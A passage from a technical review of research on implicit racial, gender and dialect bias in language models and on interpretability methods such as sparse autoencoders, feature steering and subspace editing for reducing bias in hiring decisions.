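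The questions had no correct answers, so the study could not measure whether the decisions were good. The prompts were much shorter than a real application, and similar instructions later failed in more realistic hiring tests. Every prompt contained a label or a name, so the study could not detect bias triggered by subtler cues.

### Prejudice triggered by dialect

In *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024) adapted a method from linguistics in which people hear the same message in two dialects and judge the speaker. They used 2,019 tweets in African American English and their translations into Standardized American English. For example, "I be so happy" became "I am so happy". They also used 2,000 unpaired tweets in each dialect, because real speakers differ in what they write about as well as in grammar. They put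 each text into a prompt that did not mention race, such as "a person who says … tends to be", and compared the probabilities of adjectives like "intelligent" and "lazy".

The study covered 12 models, from GPT-2 to a June 2023 version of GPT-4. To isolate the effect of human feedback, the researchers compared GPT-3, which was trained without it, with its successor GPT-3.5. The table gives the average favourability of the adjectives most strongly associated with African Americans, on a scale from −2 (very negative) to 2 (very positive).

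| How the prompt indicated race | GPT-3 | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Openly, by naming the group | 0.22 | 1.05 |
| Only through dialect | −1.15 | −1.03 |

After training with human feedback, the open associations became much more positive, while the small change in the dialect associations was not statistically significant. In this comparison, human feedback didn't make the dialect prejudice worse, but it made it harder to notice. Across the study, larger models showed less open prejudice and more dialect prejudice than smaller ones.

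Dialect also affected decisions. In imaginary trials where the only evidence was a single tweet by the defendant, the models convicted 68.7% of speakers of African American English and 62.1% of other defendants. When told the defendant was guilty of murder, they chose the death penalty for 27.7% of speakers of African American English and 22.8% of the others. They also matched speakers of African American English with less prestigious jobs. Most of the trial runs used older models trained without human feedback, but GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 each showed the same differences in convictions and death sentences. Real courts have other evidence to consider, so these results show that dialect has an effect but not how large it would be in a real trial.

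Further tests with Appalachian English and deliberately garbled text indicated that a general bias against dialects or misspellings could not adequately explain the results. Hofmann and colleagues argue that the training missed dialect as a proxy for race. In their account, developers know about open racism and filter it out, but the common human-feedback datasets contain no examples that would teach a model to treat the two dialects alike.

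### Word associations and choices between two people

GPT-4 does well on standard bias tests. *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations* (Bai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports that GPT-4 declined to guess 98% of the time when it didn't have enough information to answer a question, and that it treated groups almost equally on 70 yes-or-no decisions. Bai and colleagues therefore adapted the Implicit Association Test, as Caliskan and colleagues had done for word vectors, but used only the model's answers because OpenAI keeps GPT-4's internals secret.

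Their prompt lists words in random order and tells the model to write one of two labels, such as "boy" or "girl", after each. If $N(s, X)$ is the number of words from set $X$ that receive label $s$, the score is

$$\text{bias} = \frac{N(s_a, X_a)}{N(s_a, X_a) + N(s_a, X_b)} + \frac{N(s_b, X_b)}{N(s_b, X_a) + N(s_b, X_b)} - 1$$

which runs from −1 to 1, with 0 as neutral. In one run GPT-4 gave "girl" to seven school subjects, five of them in the humanities or arts, and "boy" to seven others, five of them in science or mathematics. The score was 5/7 + 5/7 − 1 = 0.43. In another run it paired all eight pleasant words with "white" and all eight unpleasant ones with "black", for a score of 1.

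In a companion decision test, the model wrote short profiles of two people, say Julia and Ben, then recommended one to lead a workshop on weddings and the other to lead one on management. Bai and colleagues ran both tests on GPT-3.5, GPT-4, two Claude 3 models and four models based on Meta's Llama, for 21 stereotypes. On average the models showed bias on 19 of the 21 in each test. GPT-4 tended to recommend lower-status jobs for candidates with Black, Asian, Hispanic and Arabic names than for candidates with white names. The models refused about 20% of the decision prompts but none of the word-list prompts.

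GPT-4 showed more bias when it compared two people than when it judged one. When asked only whether a female student should study science, it answered yes in 91% of cases. Recruiters usually choose between candidates, so an audit that presents one applicant at a time may miss bias that would affect hiring.

Unlike the early tests on word vectors, the association test predicted decisions. In GPT-4, a one-point rise in the association score multiplied the odds of a discriminatory decision by 2.68, enough to raise a 50% chance to 73%. This evidence is weaker than it looks because the decisions closely matched the word lists in content, and GPT-4 completed both tasks in the same prompt, so its first answer may have influenced its second.

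Jia, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit bias in safety-aligned large language models*, adapted the tests to medicine and ran them on ten models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek's. In their regressions, higher association scores went with fewer discriminatory decisions, although they conclude that associations predict such decisions. They suggest that strong cues trigger safety training, but they did not test this. The average association and decision scores for whole categories don't match well either. Associations about social class were strong (0.56) and decisions about it only slightly biased (0.12), while for religion the figures were 0.18 and 0.40.

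### When a model registers race less and stereotypes more

The words "black" and "white" in Bai and colleagues' test can refer to colours as well as people, and the bias was smaller when the test used names instead. In *Aligned but Blind*, Sun, Mao and colleagues (2025) used this ambiguity to investigate why indirect bias survives fairness training. They studied Llama 3 because Meta publishes both the base model and the version with further training.

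They wrote 9,232 prompts. Indirect ones asked the model to assign "black" and "white" to a pair of words such as "wallet" and "revolver". Open ones, matched in length and wording, asked whether it agreed that black was more related to "revolver". An unbiased model should agree with almost none of the open statements and should give "black" to the negative word half the time. The larger Llama 3, with 70 billion weights, produced these shares of biased answers:

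| Type of prompt | Base model | After further training |
|---|---|---|
| Open statement | 49.6% | 8.1% |
| Indirect, "black" and "white" | 64.1% | 91.4% |

The share hardly changed, at 93.6%, when the indirect prompt told the trained model to treat the words purely as colours, but it fell to 38.5% when first names such as DeShawn and Jake replaced the words. The trained model seemed to process the ambiguous words as colours.

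To check this, the researchers turned to the smaller Llama 3, with 8 billion weights, and swapped activations between runs, as Vig and colleagues had done with GPT-2. They recorded the activations for "black" and "white" in an indirect prompt, then inserted them into a question asking whether a placeholder word referred to race or colour. Averaging over the layers from which they took the activations, they calculated

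$$r_{\text{blind}} = \Delta P(\text{color}) - \Delta P(\text{race})$$

where each $\Delta P$ is the change in the probability of that answer. If the inserted activations raised the probability of "color" by 0.15 and lowered that of "race" by 0.04, the score would be 0.19. A positive score means that the activations represent colour more than race.

| Indirect prompt | Base model | After further training |
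|---|---|---|
| "Black" and "white" | −0.022 | 0.188 |
| The same words, described as colours | −0.022 | 0.189 |
| First names | −0.038 | −0.345 |

The base model's activations represented race and colour about equally in every case. After training, the model represented names clearly as race and the ambiguous words mainly as colour.

Sun and colleagues argue that fairness training makes a model careful about race, but only when its activations represent race. If they represent colour instead, the older association between "black" and unpleasant words can still determine the answer, so a model that represents race less can stereotype more.

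If so, making the model represent race should reduce the bias. The researchers recorded activations from the phrase "Race: black and white" and substituted them in the indirect prompts, which reduced the share of biased answers from 97.3% to 71.2%. They also made the substitution in ten neighbouring layers at a time. In layers 5 to 14 of 32, it reduced the pairing of "black" with weapons from 90% to 70%, and with negative adjectives from 100% to 75%. After layer 18 it had almost no effect, which suggests that the early layers determine which meaning a word has and the later layers build on the result.

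A more lasting correction used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which trains a small set of extra weights without changing the originals. The 431 training examples paired ambiguous sentences about "black" and "white" with responses that treated the words as racial. Adapting only the first 20 layers cut indirect bias from 97.3% to 42.3%, while adapting only the last 12 cut it to 58.7%. The table shows the effect on open statements and on BBQ, a standard set of questions about social groups, and the share of responses that gave no clear answer.

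| Layers adapted | Biased, open statements | Biased, BBQ | No clear answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.1% | 46.5% | 0.7% |
| First 20 | 11.5% | 26.4% | 3.7% |
| Last 12 | 15.1% | 40.7% | 17.4% |
| All | 0.5% | 31.1% | 16.8% |

Adapting every layer nearly eliminated open bias, but partly damaged the model's ability to follow instructions. The early layers gave the best compromise.

These results suggest that removing race from a model does not always remedy bias. A correction that makes a model less likely to recognise race may leave the stereotype in place and disable whatever was suppressing it. Bai and colleagues likewise doubt that a "race-blind" model is desirable, because it may be unable to detect stereotypes.

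The argument has limits. Sun and colleagues count an association as biased whenever someone could plausibly read it as racial, but a model that pairs "black" with "revolver" may only be matching colours. CVs contain names far more often than colour words, and with names the trained model leaned slightly against the stereotype. The base model's scores are also hard to interpret, because a model that followed the instructions poorly and answered almost at random would score close to 50% on both kinds of prompt. Some of the apparent rise in indirect bias may therefore come from the trained model being better at the task.

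The evidence about the mechanism comes from the smaller model. That model still agreed with 61.1% of the open stereotypes after Meta's training, so its caution about race can't have been very effective. The LoRA examples also described racial inequality at work, so they may have taught the model to discuss unfairness as well as to recognise race. Substituting activations gave cleaner evidence but had a smaller effect.

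The study also didn't test erasure. Fairness training had left race easy to read from names, whereas a method such as LEACE aims to remove the race signal before later layers can act on it. Making race more prominent in a hiring model could encourage disparate treatment. Sun and colleagues warn of side effects in tasks they didn't examine.

### Newer models and step-by-step reasoning

Many chatbots released since these experiments write out intermediate reasoning before they answer. Apsel and Jones (2026), in *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models*, repeated the word association test on 15 of Bai and colleagues' stereotypes, with and without reasoning. The average scores were:

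| Model | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: GPT-4.1 / o3 | 0.41 | 0.13 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.59 | 0.18 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.52 | 0.49 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.46 | 0.46 |

Without reasoning, models from 2024 and 2025 were still clearly biased on this test. With reasoning, bias fell by more than two-thirds for OpenAI and Claude, but hardly at all for Gemini and Llama. The OpenAI row compares two different models, so reasoning may not account for all of that drop. Claude's result is more reliable because the researchers could switch reasoning on and off in the same model.

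Apsel and Jones also tested neutral words that usually appear alongside positive or negative ones, such as "restore" and "cause", and found that reasoning did not weaken these associations. They therefore think reasoning is more likely to bring in values learned during fairness training than to weaken associations in general. It helped most with race and guilt, and least with skin tone and weight, where words such as "dark" and "fat" have everyday meanings unrelated to people. This fits Sun and colleagues' idea that a model's caution depends on detecting that a prompt concerns a social group, but Apsel and Jones could not check this because they had no access to activations.

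### Where stereotypes are readable and where they affect the answer

Sun and colleagues worked only in English and on one pair of words. *Tracing Stereotypes from Representation to Output in Multilingual LLMs* (Tumurchuluun, Al Ghussin and colleagues, 2026) followed stereotypes about age, disability, gender identity, appearance, social class and sexual orientation through Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and Gemma-2-9B. It used the same questions in English, Spanish, Dutch and Turkish. In one question, a grandfather and grandson are trying to book a cab by phone, and the model is asked who was uncomfortable using the phone. With no further information, Llama chose the grandfather in English, Spanish and Dutch, and correctly declined to answer in Turkish. When the text added that the grandson was struggling, Llama still chose the grandfather in Dutch.

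The researchers trained probes at every layer to distinguish texts ending in the correct answer from texts ending in the stereotyped one. They then estimated each layer's influence on the output by comparing a "clean" run, whose prompt should lead to the correct answer, with a "corrupted" one, whose prompt should invite the stereotype:

$$\text{Attr}(l) \approx \nabla_{a_l} m \cdot (a_l^{\text{clean}} - a_l^{\text{corrupted}})$$

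Here $a_l$ stands for the activations at layer $l$, and $m$ is the correct option's margin over the strongest alternative. The researchers use the gradient from the corrupted run to estimate how much $m$ would change if the clean activations replaced the corrupted ones, so they don't have to run the model again for every swap.

The probes did best in the middle layers, but estimated influence was greatest at the last layer in all three models. The two peaks were 53% of the model's depth apart in Llama, 48% in Gemma and 36% in Qwen. A late peak in influence is partly expected, since after the last layer the model does little more than convert activations into an answer. The probes may also have detected whether an answer fitted the text, not only whether it was a stereotype. Even so, the layer where a stereotype is easiest to detect is a poor guide to where it most affects the output.

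Sun and colleagues' success with early layers is consistent with this, because they changed the meaning of a word before the rest of the model used it, while the influence measure estimates how much of the difference between two runs has already reached the answer. An auditor choosing where to make a correction has to test it at several depths.

Tumurchuluun and colleagues also tried removing individual features found with sparse autoencoders, networks that express activations as combinations of a few features from a large dictionary. They selected features that responded differently to stereotyped and alternative answers, then removed them one at a time. Some removals reduced bias and others increased it. For disability, removal increased bias by 0.280 on average with one set of features for Llama, but reduced it by 0.090 with a set for Gemma. Only 6% to 18% of the features, depending on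 the set, had similar effects across English, Spanish and Dutch, and none had similar effects across social categories. Anyone who wants to reduce bias by removing a feature that seems to represent a stereotype about age may therefore need to test the removal separately in each language.

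## Searching for bias among a model's learned features, 2024 to 2026

A sparse autoencoder breaks a model's activations down into thousands or millions of features, which an auditor can search for anything that shouldn't affect a decision. Unlike training a probe, this doesn't require the auditor to choose an attribute in advance. Starting in 2024, researchers tried to correct bias by removing features that seemed responsible for it or strengthening features that seemed likely to reduce it.

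### How a sparse autoencoder learns its features

Single units in a language model are often hard to interpret because one unit may respond to several apparently unrelated subjects. The usual explanation in 2024 was superposition, the idea that a model represents more concepts than it has units by giving each concept its own direction and letting the directions overlap. A sparse autoencoder is a small extra network that tries to recover those directions. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, write the standard version as

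$$h = \text{ReLU}(W_E x + b_E), \qquad \hat{x} = W_D h + b_D$$

Here $x$ is the list of activations at one layer of the language model, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The list $h$ gives the strength of each feature and is much longer than $x$. Each column of $W_D$ is one feature's direction, and $\hat{x}$ is the attempt to rebuild $x$ by adding up the directions in proportion to their strengths. Training minimises

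$$\mathcal{L} = \|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2 + \lambda \|h\|_1$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is the sum of the feature strengths, weighted by $\lambda$, and it discourages the autoencoder from using many features at once.

Suppose the activations are (3, 4) and the dictionary contains the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The autoencoder can rebuild the activations exactly with strengths of 3 and 4 on the first two directions, or with a strength of 5 on the third alone. If $\lambda$ is 0.1, the loss is 0.7 for the first solution and 0.5 for the second, so training favours the single feature. Reducing its strength to 4.95 lowers the loss slightly, to 0.4975, because the penalty falls by more than the reconstruction error adds. Some newer designs avoid this shrinkage by dropping the penalty and keeping a fixed number of the strongest features.

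The formula contains no term for meaning or bias. The reconstruction is also incomplete. In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) trained autoencoders for Pythia-70M, a small language model, with features that outnumbered the values in each list of activations 64 to 1. The reconstructions still left out between 1% and 15% of the variation in the activations. An auditor who looked only at the features would miss any bias in that remainder.

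### How a feature gets its label

Training produces numbered features without names. To label one, researchers usually collect the passages of text on which it is strongest and ask a person or a language model what they have in common. To check the label, they give it to a language model, which predicts whether the feature will be active on new passages. The share of correct predictions is the feature's interpretability score. A high score means the label describes when the feature is active, but the test doesn't involve changing the feature or looking at the answers of the model being studied.

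Labels can be unreliable even as descriptions of features. In *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks*, Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2024) had Claude 3.5 Sonnet rate how closely each feature was related to gender or to particular professions. They gave it five passages for each feature and the five words that the feature made most likely in the output, and refined its instructions using 60 hand-labelled examples. Its agreement with the researchers' labels was then 0.44 for gender and 0.58 for profession, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. When it disagreed with them, it had usually missed a connection.

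Mahran and Simbeck (2025), in *GPT and Prejudice*, labelled features using annotated text. They trained a small model on 37 novels by ten women, including Jane Austen and the Brontës, so they would know which social themes the data contained. They ran 665 short prompts through it, such as "His wife", each marked for which of 11 concepts it contained, including gender, marriage and class. The number of features that responded selectively rose from 4 in the first layer to 147 in the seventh, and the most stable ones concerned gender and kinship. Most were weak detectors, as measured by average precision, which is 1 when a feature ranks every prompt containing a concept above every prompt without it. The mean for each layer was between 0.22 and 0.27, though a few features exceeded 0.55.

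A search can also turn up nothing, as one did for race in a model that assessed mortgage applications.

### Removing gender from a profession classifier

Marks and colleagues tested whether a person could repair a biased classifier by reading its features. They used the web biographies on which Ravfogel and colleagues had tried INLP, but made the problem as hard as possible by training only on male professors and female nurses. On that data, a classifier that recognises gender scores as well as one that recognises profession, so the labels don't show which is intended. They trained a linear classifier on Pythia-70M's activations, then tested it on equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses.

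Their method is called SHIFT, short for Spurious Human-interpretable Feature Trimming. It begins by estimating how much each feature matters to the classifier. If $m$ is the penalty for a wrong answer and $a$ is the feature's strength, its effect on the input $x$ is

$$\text{IE} = m(x \mid a = 0) - m(x)$$

the change in the penalty when the feature is set to zero. The researchers estimated these effects from gradients and kept the 67 features with substantial ones. For each one, a person read the passages on which it was strongest and the words it made more or less likely, and judged whether it was relevant to telling professors from nurses. The verdict was that 55 were irrelevant, including some that promoted female-associated language in women's biographies. Setting those 55 to zero gave the repaired classifier, which the researchers could then retrain on the original biased data.

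The table shows accuracy on the balanced test. The gender column gives the share of answers that match the person's gender when "nurse" is counted as female and "professor" as male, so 50% is ideal. The last column gives profession accuracy for the lowest-scoring of the four groups.

| Classifier | Profession | Gender | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| 55 features removed by a person | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
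| The same, then retrained | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| 55 features chosen using gender labels | 88.5% | 54.3% | 62.9% |
| 55 neurons chosen using gender labels | 75.5% | 73.2% | 41.5% |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

The original classifier had mostly learned to predict gender. After the repair and retraining, it did about as well as one trained on balanced data, even though its own training data included no male nurses or female professors. Its accuracy at predicting gender stayed close to chance after retraining on the biased data, whereas retraining after LEACE had partly brought the bias back. Selecting features by the person's judgement worked at least as well as selecting them with gender labels. Marks and colleagues wanted to try the same procedure with single neurons but gave up because they could interpret almost none of them.

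### The objection that deleting words works as well

A blog post, *SHIFT relies on token-level features to de-bias Bias in Bios probes*, argues that the task was too easy to show the value of sparse autoencoders. Of the 55 features, 10 came from the model's word vectors, which precede any layer that combines information across words. Removing only those 10 raised accuracy to 85.6%, with 72.3% for the worst group. Removing the other 45 instead gave 84% accuracy, with 58.5% for the worst group.

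The post also reports a much simpler repair. Deleting pronouns and gendered titles such as "Mr" from the biased biographies, then training an ordinary classifier on the model's first layer, gave 93.7% accuracy and 89.2% for the worst group. This is as good as SHIFT with retraining and requires no autoencoder. With the layer that Marks and colleagues had used, accuracy was only 86.5%.

Karvonen and colleagues had already found a similar result. In their replication, removing features from the word vectors alone raised accuracy from 59% to 86%, and using autoencoders throughout the model raised it only to 88%. A single autoencoder of a newer design, attached to the last of the layers they examined, reached 90%. This is some evidence that SHIFT can work without the word-level features, but a late layer can still carry information about which pronouns a biography contained. With the larger Gemma-2-2B,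 classifiers trained on the biased data relied mainly on profession anyway, so the researchers had to reverse the exercise and remove profession to make the classifier better at predicting gender. That experiment therefore provides little evidence about removing gender from larger models.

A commenter under the blog post accepts the criticism and concludes that if SHIFT worked here only because it amounted to deleting gendered words, it may fail wherever deleting words fails. Hiring is probably such a case, since Amazon's tool had picked up on words much less obvious than pronouns and titles. The commenter also points out that SHIFT can reveal an unwanted pattern nobody has noticed, whereas an engineer can delete gendered words only after realising that gender is the problem. The biographies could not test this advantage because everyone already knew what to look for.

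### Anthropic's test of 29 features

Engineers can also strengthen a feature by adding its direction to the activations while the model runs:

$$x' = x + \alpha v$$

where $v$ is the feature's direction and $\alpha$ the steering factor. A negative factor pushes the activations the opposite way. Earlier in 2024, Anthropic had turned up a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge in its model Claude 3 Sonnet, which then kept talking about the bridge. Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024), published that October, describes a more systematic test of whether steering could reduce social bias.

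The researchers picked 29 of the model's millions of features, with labels such as "gender bias awareness", "pro-life, anti-abortion" and "multiple perspectives, balanced views". They tried steering factors from −20 to 20 and first checked how much steering lowered the model's scores on a general and a medical knowledge test. The scores held up fairly well for all 29 features between −5 and 5, but dropped sharply beyond that. The *Appendix to "Evaluating Feature Steering"* (Durmus and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with the gender-bias feature and a request to complete a sentence about asking a nurse a question. Without steering, the model gave completions with both "she" and "he". At a factor of 5, it wrote "she" and added that nursing had historically been a female-dominated field. At 12, its output was a rambling passage about men in elementary teaching that didn't mention the nurse.

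Within the usable range, the researchers measured bias with BBQ, the set of questions about social groups, which covers nine kinds of bias. Moving the gender-bias feature from −5 to 5 raised the gender bias score by 10% and the age bias score by 13%, even though age has no obvious connection with the feature's label. Anthropic suggests that the model may have focused on gender bias so much that the test counted its answers as more biased. This could explain the gender result, but it is a poor explanation for the larger increase in the age score.

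Strengthening either of two other features, "neutrality and impartiality" and "multiple perspectives", tended to lower bias on all nine dimensions, as their labels suggested. The largest drops were for age, disability and physical appearance. At a factor of 5, the multiple-perspectives feature cut age bias by 17%, disability bias by 7% and the overall score by about 3%, without reducing the model's accuracy. The neutrality feature slightly reduced accuracy.

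The political results were just as mixed. The model answered multiple-choice questions about abortion and immigration, and the table shows how many percentage points the share of conservative answers changed as each feature went from −5 to 5.

| Feature | Anti-abortion answers | Anti-immigration answers |
|---|---|---|
| Pro-life, anti-abortion | +50 | +21.6 |
| Left-wing ideologies | −47 | about −25 |
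| Political neutrality | +18 | +24 |

The first two features had the expected effects on abortion. But the anti-abortion feature also had a much larger effect on immigration than a feature for immigrants taking jobs from native workers, which added only 3.9 points. The neutrality feature raised anti-abortion answers from 32% to 50%, an even split. Using it to make the model even-handed about abortion would also have changed the model's answers on immigration.

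Prompting caused similar spillover. In a small comparison, Durmus and colleagues put a paragraph of opinion in the prompt instead of steering the model. A paragraph that generally supported abortion rights led to 12.8% anti-abortion answers, and one that generally opposed abortion led to 83%. Switching from the first paragraph to the second also raised anti-immigration answers from 16.3% to 51.5%. Prompting didn't always work as intended either, since a paragraph strongly against abortion produced fewer anti-abortion answers (68%) than the milder one. On this limited evidence, the researchers judged steering and prompting comparably precise. That is a weak result for steering, because anyone can write a prompt, while training an autoencoder for a large model takes a great deal of computing.

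The experiment covered a tiny fraction of the features, and all of its bias measures were multiple-choice tests. The researchers estimated each probability from only ten sampled answers, so the figures are noisy. They applied steering to the question as well as the answer, which may have changed how the model interpreted the question.

### Why a label doesn't establish an effect

Anthropic concluded that the contexts that activate a feature need not match its effect on the output. The autoencoder's encoder weights $W_E$ determine when a feature is active, and people label the feature by reading the passages that activate it. Steering instead uses the feature's direction in the decoder weights $W_D$, and the language model's later layers determine how that direction changes the answer. A feature labelled "gender bias" may also be active both on passages that condemn stereotypes and on passages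 that repeat them, so readers can't tell from the label which of the two steering will make the model produce more of.

Duan (2026), in *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects*, offers a simple account of spillover. Let $d_f$ be the direction of the steered feature $f$, and let $\phi_j$ be the calculation that turns activations $x$ into the strength of some later feature $j$. For a small change,

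$$\Delta u_j \approx \alpha\, \nabla \phi_j(x) \cdot d_f$$

where $\Delta u_j$ is the change in the later feature's strength. If a later feature for age is sensitive to changes that partly overlap with the gender direction, it will move whenever someone steers gender. With a steering factor of 5 and a dot product of 0.1, it moves by 0.5. Because a model packs many more features into its activations than it has dimensions, some overlap is unavoidable.

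### Choosing better features to steer

Later work tried to pick features by their effects. Wang and colleagues trained 90 autoencoders on three open language models and compared each autoencoder's interpretability score with how well it steered the model. A language model gave each steered text three scores from 0 to 2, for including the intended concept, following the instruction and reading fluently. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three, so a zero on any one makes the overall score zero.

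The rank correlation between interpretability and steering performance was 0.298, meaning that the more interpretable of two randomly chosen autoencoders would also be better at steering about 65% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The researchers then chose features by how much strengthening them changed the model's probabilities for the next word. This improved steering scores by an average of 52.5% over the best earlier selection method. For features chosen this way, the correlation with interpretability disappeared. Understanding a model and changing it may therefore require different features.

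Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) reports, as an early result, that a feature's connections to later parts of the model predict whether it will steer behaviour. Duan tried to predict side effects before any steering, using 300 features in each of four models. Duan measured how consistently a feature changed the output from one text to another and how many later features it disturbed. Both were partly predictable from easily computed statistics, such as how many other features have similar directions and which words a feature directly promotes. However, the best predictor differed between models, so a rule for choosing safe features in one model can't be assumed to work in another. Choosing the features predicted to have the fewest side effects improved both measures only in GPT-2. In Llama-3.1-8B it reduced the disturbance to other features without making the effects more consistent,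 and in Pythia-70M only consistency improved reliably.

In 2025, a benchmark called AxBench showed that simple baselines steered models better than sparse autoencoders did, and that prompting worked best. Jørgensen and Hansen argue in *Steering LLMs?* (2026) that poor feature labels partly explain the autoencoders' weak results. They relabelled features using the tags that people attach to their posts on the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange. A feature was labelled "baseball" only if it was active on most posts with that tag and on few without it. They also discarded features with little influence on the output. With these labels, steering worked almost as well as LoRA, which trains a small set of extra weights, but not as well as prompting.

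Jørgensen and Hansen consider the comparison with prompting a little unfair, since developers train these models to follow instructions. That objection matters for judging autoencoders as a scientific tool, but not to an employer who only wants fairer decisions. But getting a model to mention baseball is much easier than getting it to ignore an applicant's race, so prompting's lead on AxBench doesn't show which method is better for correcting bias.

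### The return to single neurons

In 2026 several researchers questioned whether autoencoders were necessary. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) reported in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that a model's own neurons describe its computation as sparsely as autoencoder features do. In October, Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire estimated in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that roughly 90% of "neuron poles" in the open model Qwen3-32B have one main job, counting a neuron's positive and negative activations separately. Cammarata cautions that the figure depends on how many weak activations are included and on what counts as a single job.

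*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), the companion paper from Goodfire, tested written descriptions of neurons in another Qwen model. Given a description, a language model could tell passages that activated the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. But random text is an easy comparison, because an auditor would need to know whether a "gender" neuron also responds to passages about age or family, and a random sample would seldom include those.

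This contrasts with 2024, when Marks and colleagues found neurons almost impossible to interpret, but the newer work used much larger models and better tools. Even when individual neurons are readable, a decision may involve too many of them to read. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) counted how many neurons 23 open models need for each word or word fragment to keep their predictions almost unchanged. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. Nobody could read that many descriptions to find out why a model rejected one applicant, so an auditor would first have to estimate which neurons affect the decision, as SHIFT did with features.

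Anthropic's interpretability team has also moved away from trying to decompose networks completely. Lindsey (2026) says in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team now concentrates on work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, such as tracing the causes of unwanted behaviour.

The problem with labels applies to neurons too. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026), both at Anthropic, describe a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B that pushes the model to output "John", whether the name refers to the password-cracking program John the Ripper or the author of the fourth Gospel. An automated description of when the neuron activates doesn't mention John. Shone and Dunlap therefore looked at what each neuron adds to the output as well as what activates it. By this measure, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at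 once in at most about 1% of sampled cases.

*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026) selected neurons using both kinds of evidence. These neurons steered open models about as well as trained methods did, and helped an auditor find behaviours that further training had hidden in a model. They were usually worse at detecting harmful text than classifiers trained on labelled examples, so an auditor who already knows which attribute to look for may do better with a probe.

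## Correcting hiring decisions inside language models, 2025

An auditor who already suspects that race or sex affects a model's hiring decisions can look for these attributes directly in the model's activations, without searching a dictionary of features. In 2025 two pairs of researchers did this with language models that were judging applicants, then edited the activations to make the decisions more equal. The earlier correction failed when the layout of the prompt changed, but the later one worked across a range of prompts, including realistic ones in which written instructions against bias had failed.

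### A race subspace in two small models

In *On the Effectiveness and Generalization of Race Representations for Debiasing High-Stakes Decisions*, Nguyen and Tan (2025) tested Gemma 2B and Llama 3.2 3B, two small models with public weights. In the admissions task, the model decides whether to admit a university applicant, given a first name, a grade average and the numbers of clubs and strong recommendation letters. In the hiring task, it sees a first name, years of experience, a degree and the number of employee referrals. Race is indicated only by names such as Connor, Lakesha and Diego.

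To measure bias, the researchers gave the model the same qualifications $q_i$ with names from four groups $r$ (Asian, Black, Latino and White) and recorded each decision $D$ as 1 for yes or 0 for no. Over $N$ profiles, the score is

$$\text{BiasScore} = \frac{100}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \text{std-dev}_r\, D(q_i, r)$$

A profile counts as 0 if all four names get the same answer, 43 if one name gets a different answer from the other three, and 50, the maximum, if two names get one answer and two get the other.

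Gemma scored 13.5 on admissions and 8.6 on hiring. In admissions, it accepted 62% of White applicants and 50% of Black applicants. Llama favoured Asian and Latino applicants over Black and White ones. Telling Gemma not to discriminate raised its hiring score to 20.3. Other instructions made Gemma reject everyone or made Llama accept nearly everyone, which brings the score close to zero but makes the model useless for choosing between applicants.

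The researchers then searched for a race subspace, a set of directions that together carry the race a name suggests. Their method, distributed alignment search, takes two applicants, a source $s$ and a target $t$. It keeps the part of the target's activations $H(t)$ that lies outside a candidate subspace $R$ and copies the part inside $R$ from the source:

$$H' = (I - P_R)\,H(t) + P_R\,H(s)$$

Here $P_R$ is the projection onto $R$. If $R$ carries race, the model should now decide as it would if the target's application had the source's name on it. Training adjusts $R$ to make these two decisions agree as often as possible. The best subspace for Gemma had 500 of the model's 2,048 dimensions, and the decisions agreed for up to 85% of new pairs, compared with about 50% for guessing.

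To correct the bias, the researchers replaced each applicant's component in $R$ with the average over a batch of applicants. This cut Gemma's bias by 57% on admissions and 37% on hiring, and raised acceptance rates by no more than five percentage points. Deleting the subspace worked better on admissions but made Gemma reject every applicant for a job. Deleting 500 random dimensions had the same effect on both tasks, so removing a quarter of the activations may be destructive in itself. Averaging reduced Llama's bias by 32% on admissions but failed on hiring.

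The subspace from the admissions task also reduced Gemma's hiring score, from 7.3 to 2.7, although deleting random dimensions reduced it to 4.0. The subspace did not work reliably when the prompt's layout changed. When the same admissions profile appeared as a bulleted list instead of a sentence, averaging cut the acceptance rate from 41% to 4%. When the prompt stated race explicitly, averaging within the subspace worked barely better than averaging the whole layer. Nguyen and Tan concluded that engineers would probably have to tailor such corrections to each setting.

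### Company details and strict selection

The larger study, *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025), first tested written instructions to avoid bias, which had worked well in the short, invented decisions used by Tamkin and colleagues. Karvonen and Marks took 111 real résumés from information technology, gave each one names and pronouns that suggested a Black or White man or woman, and asked models whether to interview the candidate. Every prompt contained one of four instructions against bias, two of which explicitly ruled out favouring disadvantaged groups as well as harming them. The main results are averages over the four instructions.

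With only these basics in the prompt, the gaps between groups were close to zero. The researchers then added the employer's name, the job's location and a description of the company's culture from its public careers page. With Meta's details, Mistral Small 24B's gap grew from 2 to 11 percentage points, in favour of Black candidates. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash developed racial gaps of 6 to 9 points when they answered only yes or no.

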